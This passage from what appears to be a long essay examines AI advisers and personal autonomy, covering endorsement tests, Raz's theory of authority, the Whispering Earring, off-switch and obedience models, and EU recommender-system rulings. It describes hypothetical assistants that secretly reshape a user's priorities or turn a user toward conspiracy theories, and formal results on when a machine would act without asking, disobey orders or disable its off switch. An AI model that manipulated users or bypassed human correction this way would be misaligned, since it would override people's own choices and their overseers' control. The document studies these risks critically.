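Prior consent means the person agreed to the influence beforehand. Later endorsement means she is glad of the result afterwards. Informed endorsement means she still approves once she knows how the system influenced her.

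Prior consent is useful for narrow requests, such as moving £200 on payday. It is less useful for broad ones, because someone who agrees to "guidance" in January cannot foresee everything the assistant will do by December. Requiring it would also rule out some help that people welcome, such as stopping the man in Mill's example who is about to cross a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe.

If a person's later endorsement is enough to justify an intervention, it justifies the rescue at the bridge, but also interventions by anyone able to change what people want. The philosopher Fichte, whom Berlin quotes as a defender of compulsory education, said that education must work so that "you will later recognize the reasons for what I am doing now". A good teacher can say this honestly, but so can Berlin's tyrant, who teaches his subjects to want only what he allows. The ratings of Claude conversations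 show a milder form of the problem, since users who had acted on a false belief tended to approve of the conversations.

Informed endorsement can detect such cases. Suppose Ruth tells her assistant in January that living near her mother matters more than her career. The company has trained the assistant to raise users' scores on a well-being questionnaire, and people like Ruth tend to score higher after a promotion. Over the next ten months, the assistant shows her 40 stories about people who moved away for work, 36 of them happy, although it found as many unhappy stories as happy ones. It tends to mention her mother on evenings when she and Ruth have quarrelled. By November, Ruth believes her career comes first. She takes a job in another city, and a year later she is sincerely glad she did.

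The assistant passes the test of later endorsement. Now suppose an independent auditor shows Ruth which stories the assistant selected, when it mentioned her mother, and what the company was trying to achieve, and she says she would never have agreed to this. She can no longer tell whether she prefers her career because of what she has learned about her life or because of what the assistant did. The assistant therefore fails the test of informed endorsement. Ruth may still keep the job, since the test concerns how the assistant influenced her, not whether the job is good for her.

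The tests give different answers in other cases too:

| | Prior consent | Later endorsement | Informed endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth asks the assistant to save £200 each payday and is pleased with the result | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A stranger stops her from crossing a collapsing bridge | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The assistant secretly changes her priorities | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| The same, after she agreed to unspecified "life guidance" | Pass, on paper | Pass | Fail |

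Informed endorsement is an imperfect test. The system may have shaped the person to approve of its influence, like the hypnotist's victim, whose approval was implanted along with the craving. The test also depends on a full and fair account of that influence, which a company may not give if it picks its explanations by how many people they persuade. If someone objects once she knows the facts, there is strong reason to think that the system replaced her judgment. Her approval would be weaker evidence that the system helped her, because it may have shaped her to approve.

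The assistant could reduce this difficulty by telling Ruth about the influence before it begins. In January, it could say that it thinks she undervalues her career, and ask whether she would like it to collect stories, both happy and unhappy, of people who moved. She would then judge the plan by her current priorities, before the assistant could change them. She may still change her mind by November, but she would know what had been influencing her and could have stopped it at any time. This would do little for Carl, who would agree to the plan without reading it.

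## If the advice were always right, would following it still cost anything?

Carl accepts all his assistant's recommendations without reading them, and some of them could be bad for him. Suppose none are, and he always does better by following the assistant than he would alone. The best-known argument for following such an adviser comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who developed it mainly for governments and courts. Raz also thought that on some matters, an adviser's being right is not enough to justify following it.

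### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting her will to someone else's. He answers with the service conception of authority, which holds that an authority is there to serve the people it directs by helping them do what they already have good reason to do.

According to the dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, uses the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. Members already want the club to run well, so the board should decide on grounds such as whether boats can move safely. It may also consider things that matter to members only indirectly, such as how hard a rule is to enforce. Banning the toys because the chairman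 found them vulgar would violate the thesis.

The normal justification thesis holds that one person normally has authority over another if the second is likely to do better, by the reasons that apply to her, when she accepts the first person's directives as binding than when she tries to follow those reasons directly. This authority can vary by person and by subject. Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, recounts Raz's example of a pharmacologist. Most people do better by following the law on which drugs are safe to take, but a pharmacologist may know more than the legislators did. She should still follow the law in fields where she has no such knowledge.

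Finally, the pre-emption thesis holds that a directive replaces the reasons behind it. The yacht club's board weighed the fun of an inflatable slide against the danger to boats before banning it. A member who then weighs the fun against the ban is counting it twice. Himma, in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, quotes Raz's remark that an authority's decision "is not just another reason to be added to the others". Raz compares it to a court's verdict, after which the parties may not argue the same case again. The member may still think about how much fun the slide would be, but she may not act on it. The ban is what Raz calls an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons.

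Raz rejected the idea that a person should give an authority's reasons some extra weight, say 20% more than they would otherwise appear to have, and then decide for herself. She does as well as the authority when the extra weight changes her mind, but makes as many mistakes as before when she still disagrees. If Ruth is right 70% of the time and her assistant 85%, as imagined earlier, they would disagree in 36 of 100 choices. If the extra weight made her give way in 26 of those, and she had no special insight into the other ten, she would be right about 81 times, compared with 85 if she always gave way.

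With a perfect assistant the case is stronger still, since every time she held out she would be wrong.

### What a person should decide for herself

Raz's independence condition limits the argument. Even if an authority would make a person more likely to do the right thing, she should follow it only on matters where doing the right thing is more important than deciding for herself. A member of the yacht club who has no interest in water toys loses nothing by letting the board decide about them. Placani notes that another member may not meet the condition if deciding the matter herself would be an important exercise of her autonomy.

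Ruth's tax form meets the condition easily. The correct figure for her income is the same whoever works it out, and she has no particular reason to want to work it out herself. If the assistant never makes a mistake, she should let it fill in the form.

Her knee is a mixed case. Which treatment has the lower risk of infection is a factual question, and getting the right answer matters more than finding it unaided. But she also has to decide how much pain she would accept this year for a better chance of running in five years. Some patients would gladly leave that choice to a surgeon who knew them well, while others would insist on making it themselves even if someone could predict their answer. So the condition may hold for one part of a decision but not another, and for one patient but not another. In an emergency, when a delay could make her lose the leg, getting the treatment right would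 matter more than her deciding either part herself.

Now suppose Ruth has a new partner, Tom, who asks her to marry him. The assistant correctly predicts that she would be happier married to him than not. The independence condition seems designed for this kind of choice, because most people would think it more important that Ruth decide whom to marry than that she get the best available husband. If the assistant has found that Tom was violent to his last wife, she should want to know. But she can learn this and still make the decision, whereas following an instruction to marry or refuse him would leave her nothing to decide.

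The condition applies to one matter at a time, which may be a weakness. What Ruth eats, which friend she phones and which novel she reads are all trivial choices, and each would meet the condition on its own. But if the assistant makes all of them for thirty years, it will have settled much of what her life is like, even though no single choice was important enough for her to insist on making it.

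### Does being right give anyone a right to direct others?

Himma rejects the normal justification thesis both as a reason for an individual to accept someone's authority and as a test of whether a state is legitimate. His objection, stated in the paper's title, is that being smarter than someone doesn't give you a right to tell them what to do.

In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall (2011) argues that better compliance is the wrong kind of reason for authority. Suppose Ruth's neighbour is an accountant, and Ruth would pay the right tax more reliably if she treated the neighbour's tax advice as binding. That gives Ruth a good reason to listen, but it does not entitle the neighbour to demand that she claim an allowance or to reproach her if she forgets. Darwall agrees with Raz that genuine authority creates exclusionary reasons, but thinks this is because people are accountable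 to the authority for obeying. *The Authority of Law* similarly holds that an exercise of authority creates an obligation owed to the authority, which can then call the person to account.

Raz has a partial answer. According to Placani, he accepted that his two conditions are not always sufficient, and that authority may also depend on other moral considerations. This concedes something to his critics, since accuracy alone would then give the neighbour no right over Ruth.

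The dispute matters less for an adviser like Ruth's assistant, which makes no demands and which she can ignore without wronging anyone. She can give up the claim that accuracy confers a right and still use the normal justification thesis to decide whether following the advice is sensible, as she might with a doctor or a weather forecaster. The objection becomes relevant only when someone attaches a duty to the advice. If her insurer refused to pay for surgery because the assistant had recommended physiotherapy, the insurer would need a right to refuse, perhaps from a term in her contract, and the quality of the recommendation would not give it one.

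### A habit that can be interrupted

Quigley objects to exclusionary reasons on different grounds, and his objection applies to advisers as well as governments. He imagines a pandemic in which the government has divided the country into districts and reasonably forbidden travel between them. A relative whom one woman loves is ill a few streets away, across a district boundary, and cannot get proper care. The woman accepts that the government knows more about epidemics than she does. But the officials who drew the boundary knew nothing about her relative, and if their order excludes her own reasons for crossing it, she has to stay at home. Quigley calls her position accidental expertise, because she happens to have information about one application of a rule on which she is no expert.

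Raz allows people to disobey when a mistake is so clear that they can see it without working through the reasoning. For example, if every figure on Ruth's tax form is in whole pounds and the total ends in 37 pence, she can see that something is wrong without adding the figures again. Quigley replies that many mistakes are not obvious but still look suspicious, and that the sensible response to these is to stop and think. For example, in early 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised that masks were useful for medical staff but not for the general public. A reader without medical training could see that the two halves of this advice fitted together badly, but not what the right advice was.

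Quigley would replace exclusionary deference with a habit of obedience. A habit is automatic, so it saves time and effort, but something unusual can interrupt it and prompt the person to deliberate. She should then allow for her own bias. He suggests that she might disobey only if she is, say, more than 75% confident, because 51% confidence is too little to act on.

Invented figures show what Ruth could gain from such a habit. Suppose she has accidental expertise in ten of her 100 choices. In those ten she would be right nine times and her assistant five times, and in the other 90 the assistant would be right 80 times. She gets 85 right if she follows every recommendation, and 89 if she follows by habit but uses her own judgment in those ten. Unlike Beth, who checks ten recommendations at random, Ruth stops where something seems wrong.

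The gain disappears if the assistant is never wrong. Every interruption is then a false alarm, and the habit wastes a little of Ruth's time and gives her a worse result whenever she acts on her doubts. Quigley's case against exclusionary deference therefore depends on the authority being fallible, as every real authority is.

### Knowing that an adviser is right

Raz requires that people be able to know whether an authority is legitimate, since an authority cannot help someone who cannot recognise it. Placani doubts that people can meet this requirement, for reasons that apply at least as much to an adviser.

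One of her points relies on the difference between believing something and accepting it for a purpose. A sailor may steer by an old chart because it is the best one on board, without believing that every rock is in the right place. Placani argues that the normal justification thesis gives people a reason only to act as if an authority were legitimate. Ruth could likewise book physiotherapy on the assumption that the assistant is right about her knee, without knowing whether it is.

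Right reason can also be vague. Ruth wants to be a good daughter, but no exact number of visits makes her one. If the assistant has her visit her mother every third weekend instead of every second, she may not be able to tell whether the change has brought her closer to doing what she ought to do.

A good record is only limited evidence that an assistant is always right. An assistant that was wrong 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting 100 recommendations in a row right.

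Placani's remaining objection is that some values have no common measure. To apply the independence condition, Ruth must compare the value of choosing well with the value of choosing for herself. She may be unable to say whether being 15 percentage points more likely to marry the right person is worth letting the assistant pick him. Unlike the other two objections, this one does not get easier to answer as the assistant improves, because even if Ruth knew it was infallible, she would still have to decide how much choosing for herself was worth.

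### The Whispering Earring

The blogger Scott Alexander's short story "The Whispering Earring," from the post *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (Scott, 2012), imagines an adviser that is always right and has a record nobody can doubt. The earring whispers advice to its wearer, always in the form "Better for you if you..." The advice is not always the best possible, but it is always better than what the wearer would have thought of, and it serves the wearer's own happiness rather than some other goal. A book records the lives of 274 wearers, none of whom regretted following the advice. All who disobeyed it regretted doing so.

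The earring first whispers that its wearer would be better off taking it off. If she ignores this, it never repeats the suggestion. It begins by advising her on major decisions and moves on to when she should go to bed and what she should eat for breakfast. Eventually it directs her individual muscles in a language of hisses and clicks, which she comes to obey automatically. She usually ends up rich and much loved, with a large and happy family. But the priests who prepare the wearers for burial find that the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in reasoning, has wasted away, while the parts that control reflexes have grown. A visiting sage talks to the earring for two hours, takes it off and advises the city to lock it away.

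Most readers take the story as a warning. The wearer's life goes extremely well, but by the end hardly anyone is left to live it. One early reader did not mind, and asked why it mattered who lived such a life as long as someone did. Scott Alexander asked in reply whether she would swallow a parasitic worm that ate her brain, took over her goals and then lived much the same life, only better.

A reply from 2026 rejects this reading. It argues that if the neocortex has wasted away and the wearer still loves her family and enjoys her usual breakfast, her memories and tastes must be somewhere, and the only place left is the earring. The earring has therefore extended her mind and eventually come to house it. The reply draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that what matters in survival is psychological continuity. It compares the earring to medication for attention deficit, which helps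 people do what they already wanted to, and to a wheelchair, which helps a person get around even though his legs weaken further. On this view, the opening warning is a kind of informed consent, because the earring knows that some people would regard what follows as death and gives them the chance to refuse.

The reply is fairly persuasive about the brain tissue, because if everything the neocortex used to do really continues in the earring, it is hard to see why the material should matter so much. It is less persuasive about the decisions. In the science fiction writer Greg Egan's stories, which both sides mention, a jewel in a person's head learns to respond exactly as the brain would and then replaces it. The jewel makes the decisions the person would have made, while the earring makes better ones. A critic of the reply compares the wearer to the chess champion Magnus Carlsen if he copied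 the program Stockfish's moves, and says he would win more games but play less chess. The earring must contain a detailed model of the wearer to please her, but it could use that model only to predict her reactions and never to make the decisions.

Even if the reply works for the earring, it does not work for Carl's assistant. The assistant holds records about him and, judging by tests of digital twins, may answer new questions with what people in general would say. If Carl stopped thinking, the software would not do his thinking for him in the way the reply requires.

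Another early reader complained that the wearers' atrophied brains make the earring too easy to refuse, and proposed a more tempting device called "consequence glasses". These would change how things look and taste, so that salad tasted wonderful and swindlers looked like swindlers. The wearer would set the strength with a knob, and every choice would still feel like her own. Anyone who thinks people lose something by following perfect advice should be able to say what they lose without relying on brain damage.

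### Mill's argument about exercise

A perfect adviser would defeat Mill's claim that people know their own lives best, but not his argument in the chapter on individuality in *On Liberty*. Mill argues there that mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only with use. Someone who lets others choose his plan of life needs only an ape's ability to imitate, while someone who chooses for himself has to observe, foresee, gather information, decide, and have the self-control to keep to his decision.

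Mill admits that a person might be guided along a good path and kept out of harm's way without using their own judgment, but he asks what that person's worth as a human being would be. He also imagines machines in human form that build houses, fight battles and say prayers, and thinks it would be a considerable loss to exchange people for them. So he had considered something like the earring and still thought a person would lose something by following it.

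The argument combines an empirical claim with a claim about what is valuable. The empirical claim is that the ability to choose weakens when people don't use it. This is plausible, but no one knows how fast it happens, and in the film experiments, people who had been copying an AI could still think for themselves when ten cents was at stake. A person can also follow advice and still exercise her judgment. Amir, who works through every recommendation, may judge treatments and jobs better after a year than he did before, much as a chess player can improve by studying a computer's moves.

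Mill also claims that these abilities are worth having for their own sake, which could still be true if the adviser were always right. But this does not show that Ruth should choose her own treatment. She could exercise her abilities by playing chess, working or advising her friends, and leave decisions about her own life to the assistant. Mill gives a further reason against that when he writes that a person's own way of arranging his life is the best "because it is his own mode". This reason concerns whose decision it is, so it would still apply however much Ruth used her abilities elsewhere.

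### Losing a skill and losing authorship

A person loses a skill when she can no longer do something she once could, and she loses authorship of a decision when her own judgments and values no longer settle it. The earring causes both losses at once, so it is hard to tell which one readers object to.

Suppose Ruth decides how much to give to charity and how much to save, and the assistant handles her tax. After ten years she could not fill in the form herself. She has lost a skill, much as people lost the ability to use a slide rule, but what she does with her money still reflects what she cares about. If the assistant never fails, it is hard to find anything wrong with this.

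Now take Helen, a marriage counsellor who spends every working day judging whether couples suit each other, and who is good at it and getting better. When her own assistant tells her to marry a man called Paul, she does so without considering whether she wants to. Her skills are intact and the assistant is right about Paul, but the decision was not hers, because she did not exercise her right to choose her husband. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* compares people in this position to a political leader who keeps her office but has no real power to decide.

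If Paul asks Helen why she married him, she can only answer that the assistant told her to. He may mind this even if the marriage is as happy as any could be, because he wanted her to choose him. A marriage or a close friendship is good partly because each person has chosen the other, and nobody else can do Helen's choosing for her, however accurately they predict how the marriage will go.

A defender of Helen could point to arranged marriages. Some people marry on their parents' recommendation and later stand behind the marriage completely. Helen might too. If she comes to love Paul and stays for reasons of her own, the marriage becomes her own choice, even though she married him on the assistant's recommendation. The loss can therefore be temporary. It lasts as long as she follows the advice without reasons of her own, and it becomes permanent if she asks the assistant every year whether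 to stay and does whatever it recommends.

The consequence glasses fall somewhere between Ruth's tax form and Helen's wedding. A wearer who knowingly turns the knob so that cigarettes taste stale is acting on her own decision to stop smoking, as Dan does when he has an assistant keep wine out of his groceries. If she turns it up until the right husband glows, the glasses will have determined her choice even though she feels that she is choosing, so the feeling of having chosen is poor evidence that a choice was one's own.

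### What an infallible adviser could not give back

Some of these harms exist only because real advisers fail. If Carl's assistant were infallible, there would be no errors for him to miss, and Ruth would have no use for Quigley's interruptions. People would also have little need to keep their own skills as a safeguard, provided that the assistant was always available. But assuming that it will always be available is as demanding as assuming that it is always right. A company can raise its prices or close, and someone who has forgotten how to choose would then be in trouble even if every past recommendation had been right.

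A person can lose authorship of a choice even when the advice is right, so better advice cannot reduce this loss. Not every choice involves it. Ruth gives up nothing worth keeping when she lets the assistant do her tax, perhaps something when it weighs pain against mobility for her, and a great deal if it picks her husband. People will disagree about which choices involve a loss, and someone who cares only about results will think none do.

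But a person who cares only about results has trouble explaining why the earring's first advice is to take it off. In the story, the earring is always right, so the wearer would be better off without it, even though everything it recommends afterwards succeeds. One early reader suggested that a wearer's own judgment might have grown if she had gone without the earring. Another pointed out that someone who wants to solve a Sudoku puzzle does not want to be told the answer. The same may be true of Ruth's decision about whether to marry Tom. If making that decision herself is part of what is good for her, an adviser that is always right would tell her what it knows about Tom but refuse to tell her whether to marry him.

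## When do designers' formal models let a system overrule the person?

Some AI researchers have worked out mathematically when a machine should leave a decision to the person it serves and when it should go ahead without them. They mostly use assistance games, models in which a person and a machine share one score but only the person knows how to calculate it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) lists three principles behind these models. The machine's only objective is to satisfy the person's preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and the person's behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

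The score measures how good an outcome is for the person by her own standards. The models allow for mistakes, so she can choose an option that scores lower than another available to her.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) reduces the problem to one decision. A machine must decide whether to take an action, such as booking Ruth's knee operation. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she can let it go ahead or stop it.

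Suppose that, as far as the machine can tell, the operation is worth +10 to Ruth with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Ruth knows which it is, and doing nothing is worth 0. The three options then have these expected values:

- Acting alone: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4
- Switching off: 0
- Letting Ruth decide, if she never errs: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The machine gains 3 by asking, because she would stop the operation whenever it was bad for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

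Now suppose Ruth makes the wrong choice with probability *ε*, whether the operation is good or bad for her. Letting her decide yields:

0.7 × 10(1 − *ε*) − 0.3 × 10*ε* = 7 − 10*ε*

This equals 4 when *ε* is 0.3. If she errs more often than that, she is better off if the machine books the operation without asking. The threshold equals the machine's own chance of being wrong because a good result gains as much as a bad one loses. In that case, the machine should ask only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. With the success rates imagined earlier, Ruth would be wrong 30% of the time and her assistant 15%, so the assistant should not ask her.

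| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Acting alone | Asking someone who never errs | Asking someone who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

A machine that is certain what is good for a person gains nothing by asking her, and does worse if she ever errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same result with a different model of human error. If the machine is certain, the value of asking is an average of the values of acting and not acting, weighted by how likely the person is to choose each, so it can't be higher than the better of the two.

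Certainty here means the machine's own confidence, which may be misplaced. An overconfident machine stops checking with the person for the same reason a well-informed one does, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that such a machine will be hard to correct. They also warn that a machine that is too uncertain is of little use. They don't think every person should be able to switch a machine off, and they give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool.

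The model assumes that people err less when more is at stake, so their mistakes are mostly on unimportant matters. By its formula, someone who errs 30% of the time when 10 points are at stake would err only about once in 4,800 times when 100 are. A machine that relied on this would make small decisions itself and leave large ones to the person. This result is reassuring, but the assumption is doubtful for transformative choices such as having a child.

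Carl approves every action, so asking him is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, the same as acting without asking. When the person always approves, the off switch adds nothing to the score, so the machine has no reason in this model to preserve it.

### When the machine has seen more

The off-switch game assumes that Ruth knows everything relevant that the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a woman wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that suits either the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

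| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The overall average is then 1. Although the user is perfectly rational, the assistant serves her better by running old code without asking and asking only about new code, which raises the average to 1.75.

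Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the person more information, or the assistant less, makes it best for the assistant to ask her less often. But they prove that if the assistant can tell her everything it has observed, she can make every decision without any loss. In the file example, she would then run the code only when it suited her computer, for an average of 2, which is higher than under either of the other arrangements. This supports telling Ruth about Tom instead of deciding for her, but it is less help when the assistant's knowledge consists of ten years of her messages, which it could never fully convey.

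Asking is valuable in these models only because the answer carries information. Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that a machine might still not ask, either because it doesn't value learning or because it does but isn't certain it would learn what people actually prefer.

### When disobedience helps, and when it backfires

In the off-switch game, the machine proposes an action and the person responds. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) reverses the roles. The person gives orders, and the machine uses them to estimate what she cares about. It then does whatever is best according to that estimate, even if she ordered something else.

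A machine with a correct model of a fallible person provably does better for her than one that always obeys. Complete obedience is best only if she never errs. In the long run, the machine that can disobey follows her orders only when they are the best choice. Its advantage over the obedient machine is eventually larger for people who make more mistakes, but it takes longer to learn what they want because their orders are poorer evidence of it.

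The result can reverse if the machine's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose Ruth's assistant assumes that she chooses trains only by price and journey time. She keeps ordering a slower, more expensive train because it stops in her mother's town, where she breaks her journey. However the assistant weighs price against time, that train is never the best choice, so it treats every order as a mistake and books the fast one. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, machines whose models lacked such features disobeyed too often and could do worse than machines that always obeyed. Machines whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than those that always obeyed.

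Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect when the machine's model is missing features that matter to the person. The machine obeys the first ten orders unconditionally. For each one, it checks whether an estimate of the person's preferences based on that order alone would have led it to the same action. If the estimate often would have led to a different action, the model is probably missing something, and the machine should go on obeying. In the simulations, this check helped when features were missing and did no harm when none were.

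They advise that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should "err on the side of obedience". *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) starts from a similar concern, that the first version of an advanced system may contain errors and should accept human redirection despite them. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) accept that a machine may sometimes have to refuse an order. They add that the machine may be wrong, so its operators should sometimes be able to reject the refusal.

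A person can also look unreliable because her choice is hard. If Ruth's career and her life near her mother are on a par, she may pick one on Monday and the other on Friday. Benavoli and colleagues prove that someone who must choose between options she cannot compare will appear irrational to the machine. If Ruth reversed herself often enough for the machine to set *ε* at 0.4, it would decide for her in the knee operation example. The machine would therefore be most likely to take over the kind of choice that, on Ruth Chang's account, only the person choosing can settle, by committing herself.

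Developers often collect training data by showing people two answers and making them pick one, which invites this mistake. Benavoli and colleagues want machines to allow for options a person can't compare. They also want a machine to represent how unsure it is about a person's preferences, because a machine that relies on a single best guess has no reason to consult anyone who is less than perfectly rational.

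### Which self should the system serve?

The models so far assume that the person's preferences stay the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study machines that serve people whose preferences change, sometimes because of the machine. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant must go against either her earlier preference or her present one.

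The assistant could also avoid the conflict by changing her. If it aims to maximise her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health may work better than encouraging good habits. She would then end up eating badly and sincerely content, a result that would have horrified her at the start.

In another example, an assistant can leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. He rates the first exposure at −100, but once he believes, he rates each further one at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, showing him conspiracy theories ten times scores −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. An assistant that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings at each moment will therefore convert him, although he did not want it to.

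Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for whose preferences should count:

| Rule | Whose preferences count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| Final | Those she ends up with | Any influence passes if she approves afterwards |
| Initial | Those she started with | Her later changes of mind do not count |
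| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | The system cannot help her improve on them, and may still influence her |
| Constrained real-time | Her current ones, provided they develop as they would have without the system | Helpful change is blocked, often leaving nothing to do |
| Myopic | Her current ones, looking only one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the system cannot plan |
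| Privileged | One set that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Unanimous | All those she could come to have, each of which must rate the result at least as good as having no system | A single objection can block everything |

The first two rules resemble common practice. Recommender systems that learn from engagement come close to the real-time rule, and training a language model on people's ratings of its finished answers comes close to the final rule. The final rule has the same weakness as the test of later endorsement.

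A system that serves a person's initial preferences gains nothing by changing what the person wants, but it can still harm them. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Derek, a case they adapt from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it, and he would hate being one. A system that served his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, miserable, after he had lost that ambition. Serving the preferences he would have had without the system gives the same result, since he would have gone on wanting to be a poet.

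Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition is an example of the privileged rule, which works only if the designers choose the right set of preferences. A short planning horizon doesn't remove the problem either. Clickbait attracts attention now but reduces trust later, and Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

The two most cautious rules prevent most bad influence, but they also prevent good influence. Suppose a man is proud of never apologising, and an assistant could help him see how this harms his marriage. He would be grateful later, but he objects now, so the unanimous rule forbids the assistant to help. A therapist who followed that rule could do little for many patients.

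Better data would not solve this, because Carroll and colleagues already assume that the designers know all of a person's possible preferences and what would cause each change. They also point out that the numbers in the conspiracy theory example could equally describe welcome influence, such as the assistant getting Bob to take up running, which he hates at first and then loves. Someone has to judge which changes are legitimate, and the formal model gives no way to do so. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, since people help one another acceptably without a theory of which self to serve.

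Researchers have since looked for ways to make that judgment. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates legitimate changes in moral preferences from illegitimate ones by their causes. If someone's later answers ignore information she used to consider, a designer might reasonably rely on her earlier ones. By that standard, what Carl chose before he stopped reading would be better evidence of his values than anything he has approved since. But a system would need information about why he changed, which his approvals do not record.

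*HorizonBench* (2026), a test of whether AI models keep up with changing users, treats a user's current preference as the correct one. This is sensible within the test, where each change follows a known life event. Applied to Ruth, the same rule would make her new priority correct even if her assistant had caused it through the stories it selected. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects that judging systems by whether they satisfy expressed preferences cannot distinguish one that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they want. It proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift preferences, measured against a baseline. Such limits would slow the man's progress towards apologising as much as Bob's towards conspiracy theories. The baseline is also hard to establish for someone like Ruth, because nobody observed the year she would have had without her assistant.

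### A value for deciding

In the off-switch game, Ruth's decision matters only as information about the operation. If the machine could get the same information from her medical records, it would lose nothing by leaving her out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources of information might disable its off switch, consult those sources and then decide. Carroll and colleagues note a related gap in their models of changing preferences, where people can rate what happens to them but cannot explicitly object to how they came to want it. They say that adding such objections might better capture personal autonomy.

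Other researchers have the machine increase a person's power instead of satisfying her preferences. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) does this without estimating what she wants, but justifies it by proving that, under certain assumptions, it guarantees her a minimum average reward. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) makes power itself the aim and defines it as the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. In one of its examples, a working pause button adds a point to the person's power, and a button that destroys the machine adds another. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) tries to derive a machine's acceptance of human correction from an objective of this kind.

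These proposals value Ruth's ability to decide for its own sake, but not her use of it. Amir and Carl have the same buttons, so they have the same power. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) comes closer to valuing the act of deciding. It tests whether assistants leave an important choice, such as whether to quit a job, to the user, even when the user pleads with them to make it. Its reason is that deciding for users could weaken their position as the ultimate source of their own actions.

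None of these papers adds a value for making the decision oneself to the off-switch game, so this extension is only an illustration. Suppose that making the decision about her knee is worth 2 to Ruth, whichever option she picks. Letting her decide then yields 9 − 10*ε*, while acting alone still yields 4. The threshold for her error rate rises from 0.3 to 0.5, so the machine should leave the decision to her unless she would err more than half the time. Even a machine that was certain about the operation should ask her if she erred less than 20% of the time, because 12 − 10*ε* would then exceed 10.

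The right value would depend on the choice. It might be 0 for Ruth's tax form. For marriage it might be 7 or more, which in this example would leave the decision to her however often she was wrong. This would put a number on Raz's condition that some matters are more important to decide for oneself than to get right.

A machine could not easily learn the number from behaviour. If Ruth accepted 100 recommendations, it would probably infer that she cares little about deciding, although she may have thought the advice was good. It would also have to avoid counting the 2 for approvals like Carl's, which look the same as Amir's but involve no decision.

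## What do system designers reply, and do the replies hold?

Companies usually defend their products with informal arguments rather than formal models. They point out that nobody has to use a recommender or an assistant, that most users keep coming back, and that people relied on advice long before computers existed. Some defenders go further and argue that a system may steer people if it improves their lives, or that a well-designed system can protect people's autonomy and even make them think harder.

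### A switch that users can turn off

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to offer a version of their recommender systems that does not rely on profiling. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that the rule also covers personalised advertisements, since recommender systems select those too. The European Commission presents the rule as a way for people to decide for themselves whether they want personalised recommendations. If Ruth knows about this option and doesn't use it, a designer can say that she has chosen the personalised feed.

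That argument holds only if people can find the switch and profiling stays off once they use it. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes how the non-profiled feed on Facebook and Instagram was hard to find, and how the apps went back to the profiled one whenever a user opened another section or restarted the app. The Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over this in September 2025. It said that people who used the non-profiled feed also lost direct access to features such as private messages (Bits of Freedom, 2025).

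The District Court of Amsterdam ruled against Meta on 2 October 2025. It did not accept that users who tap from one section to another are deliberately cancelling an earlier choice, and it held that making them choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue". Meta had said the changes would take six to twelve months, but made them in about three. They apply only in the Netherlands. An appeal court upheld the ruling in March 2026, and Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. EDRi (2026) similarly argues in a complaint about YouTube that a setting is not easily accessible if users have to search through numerous menus for it.

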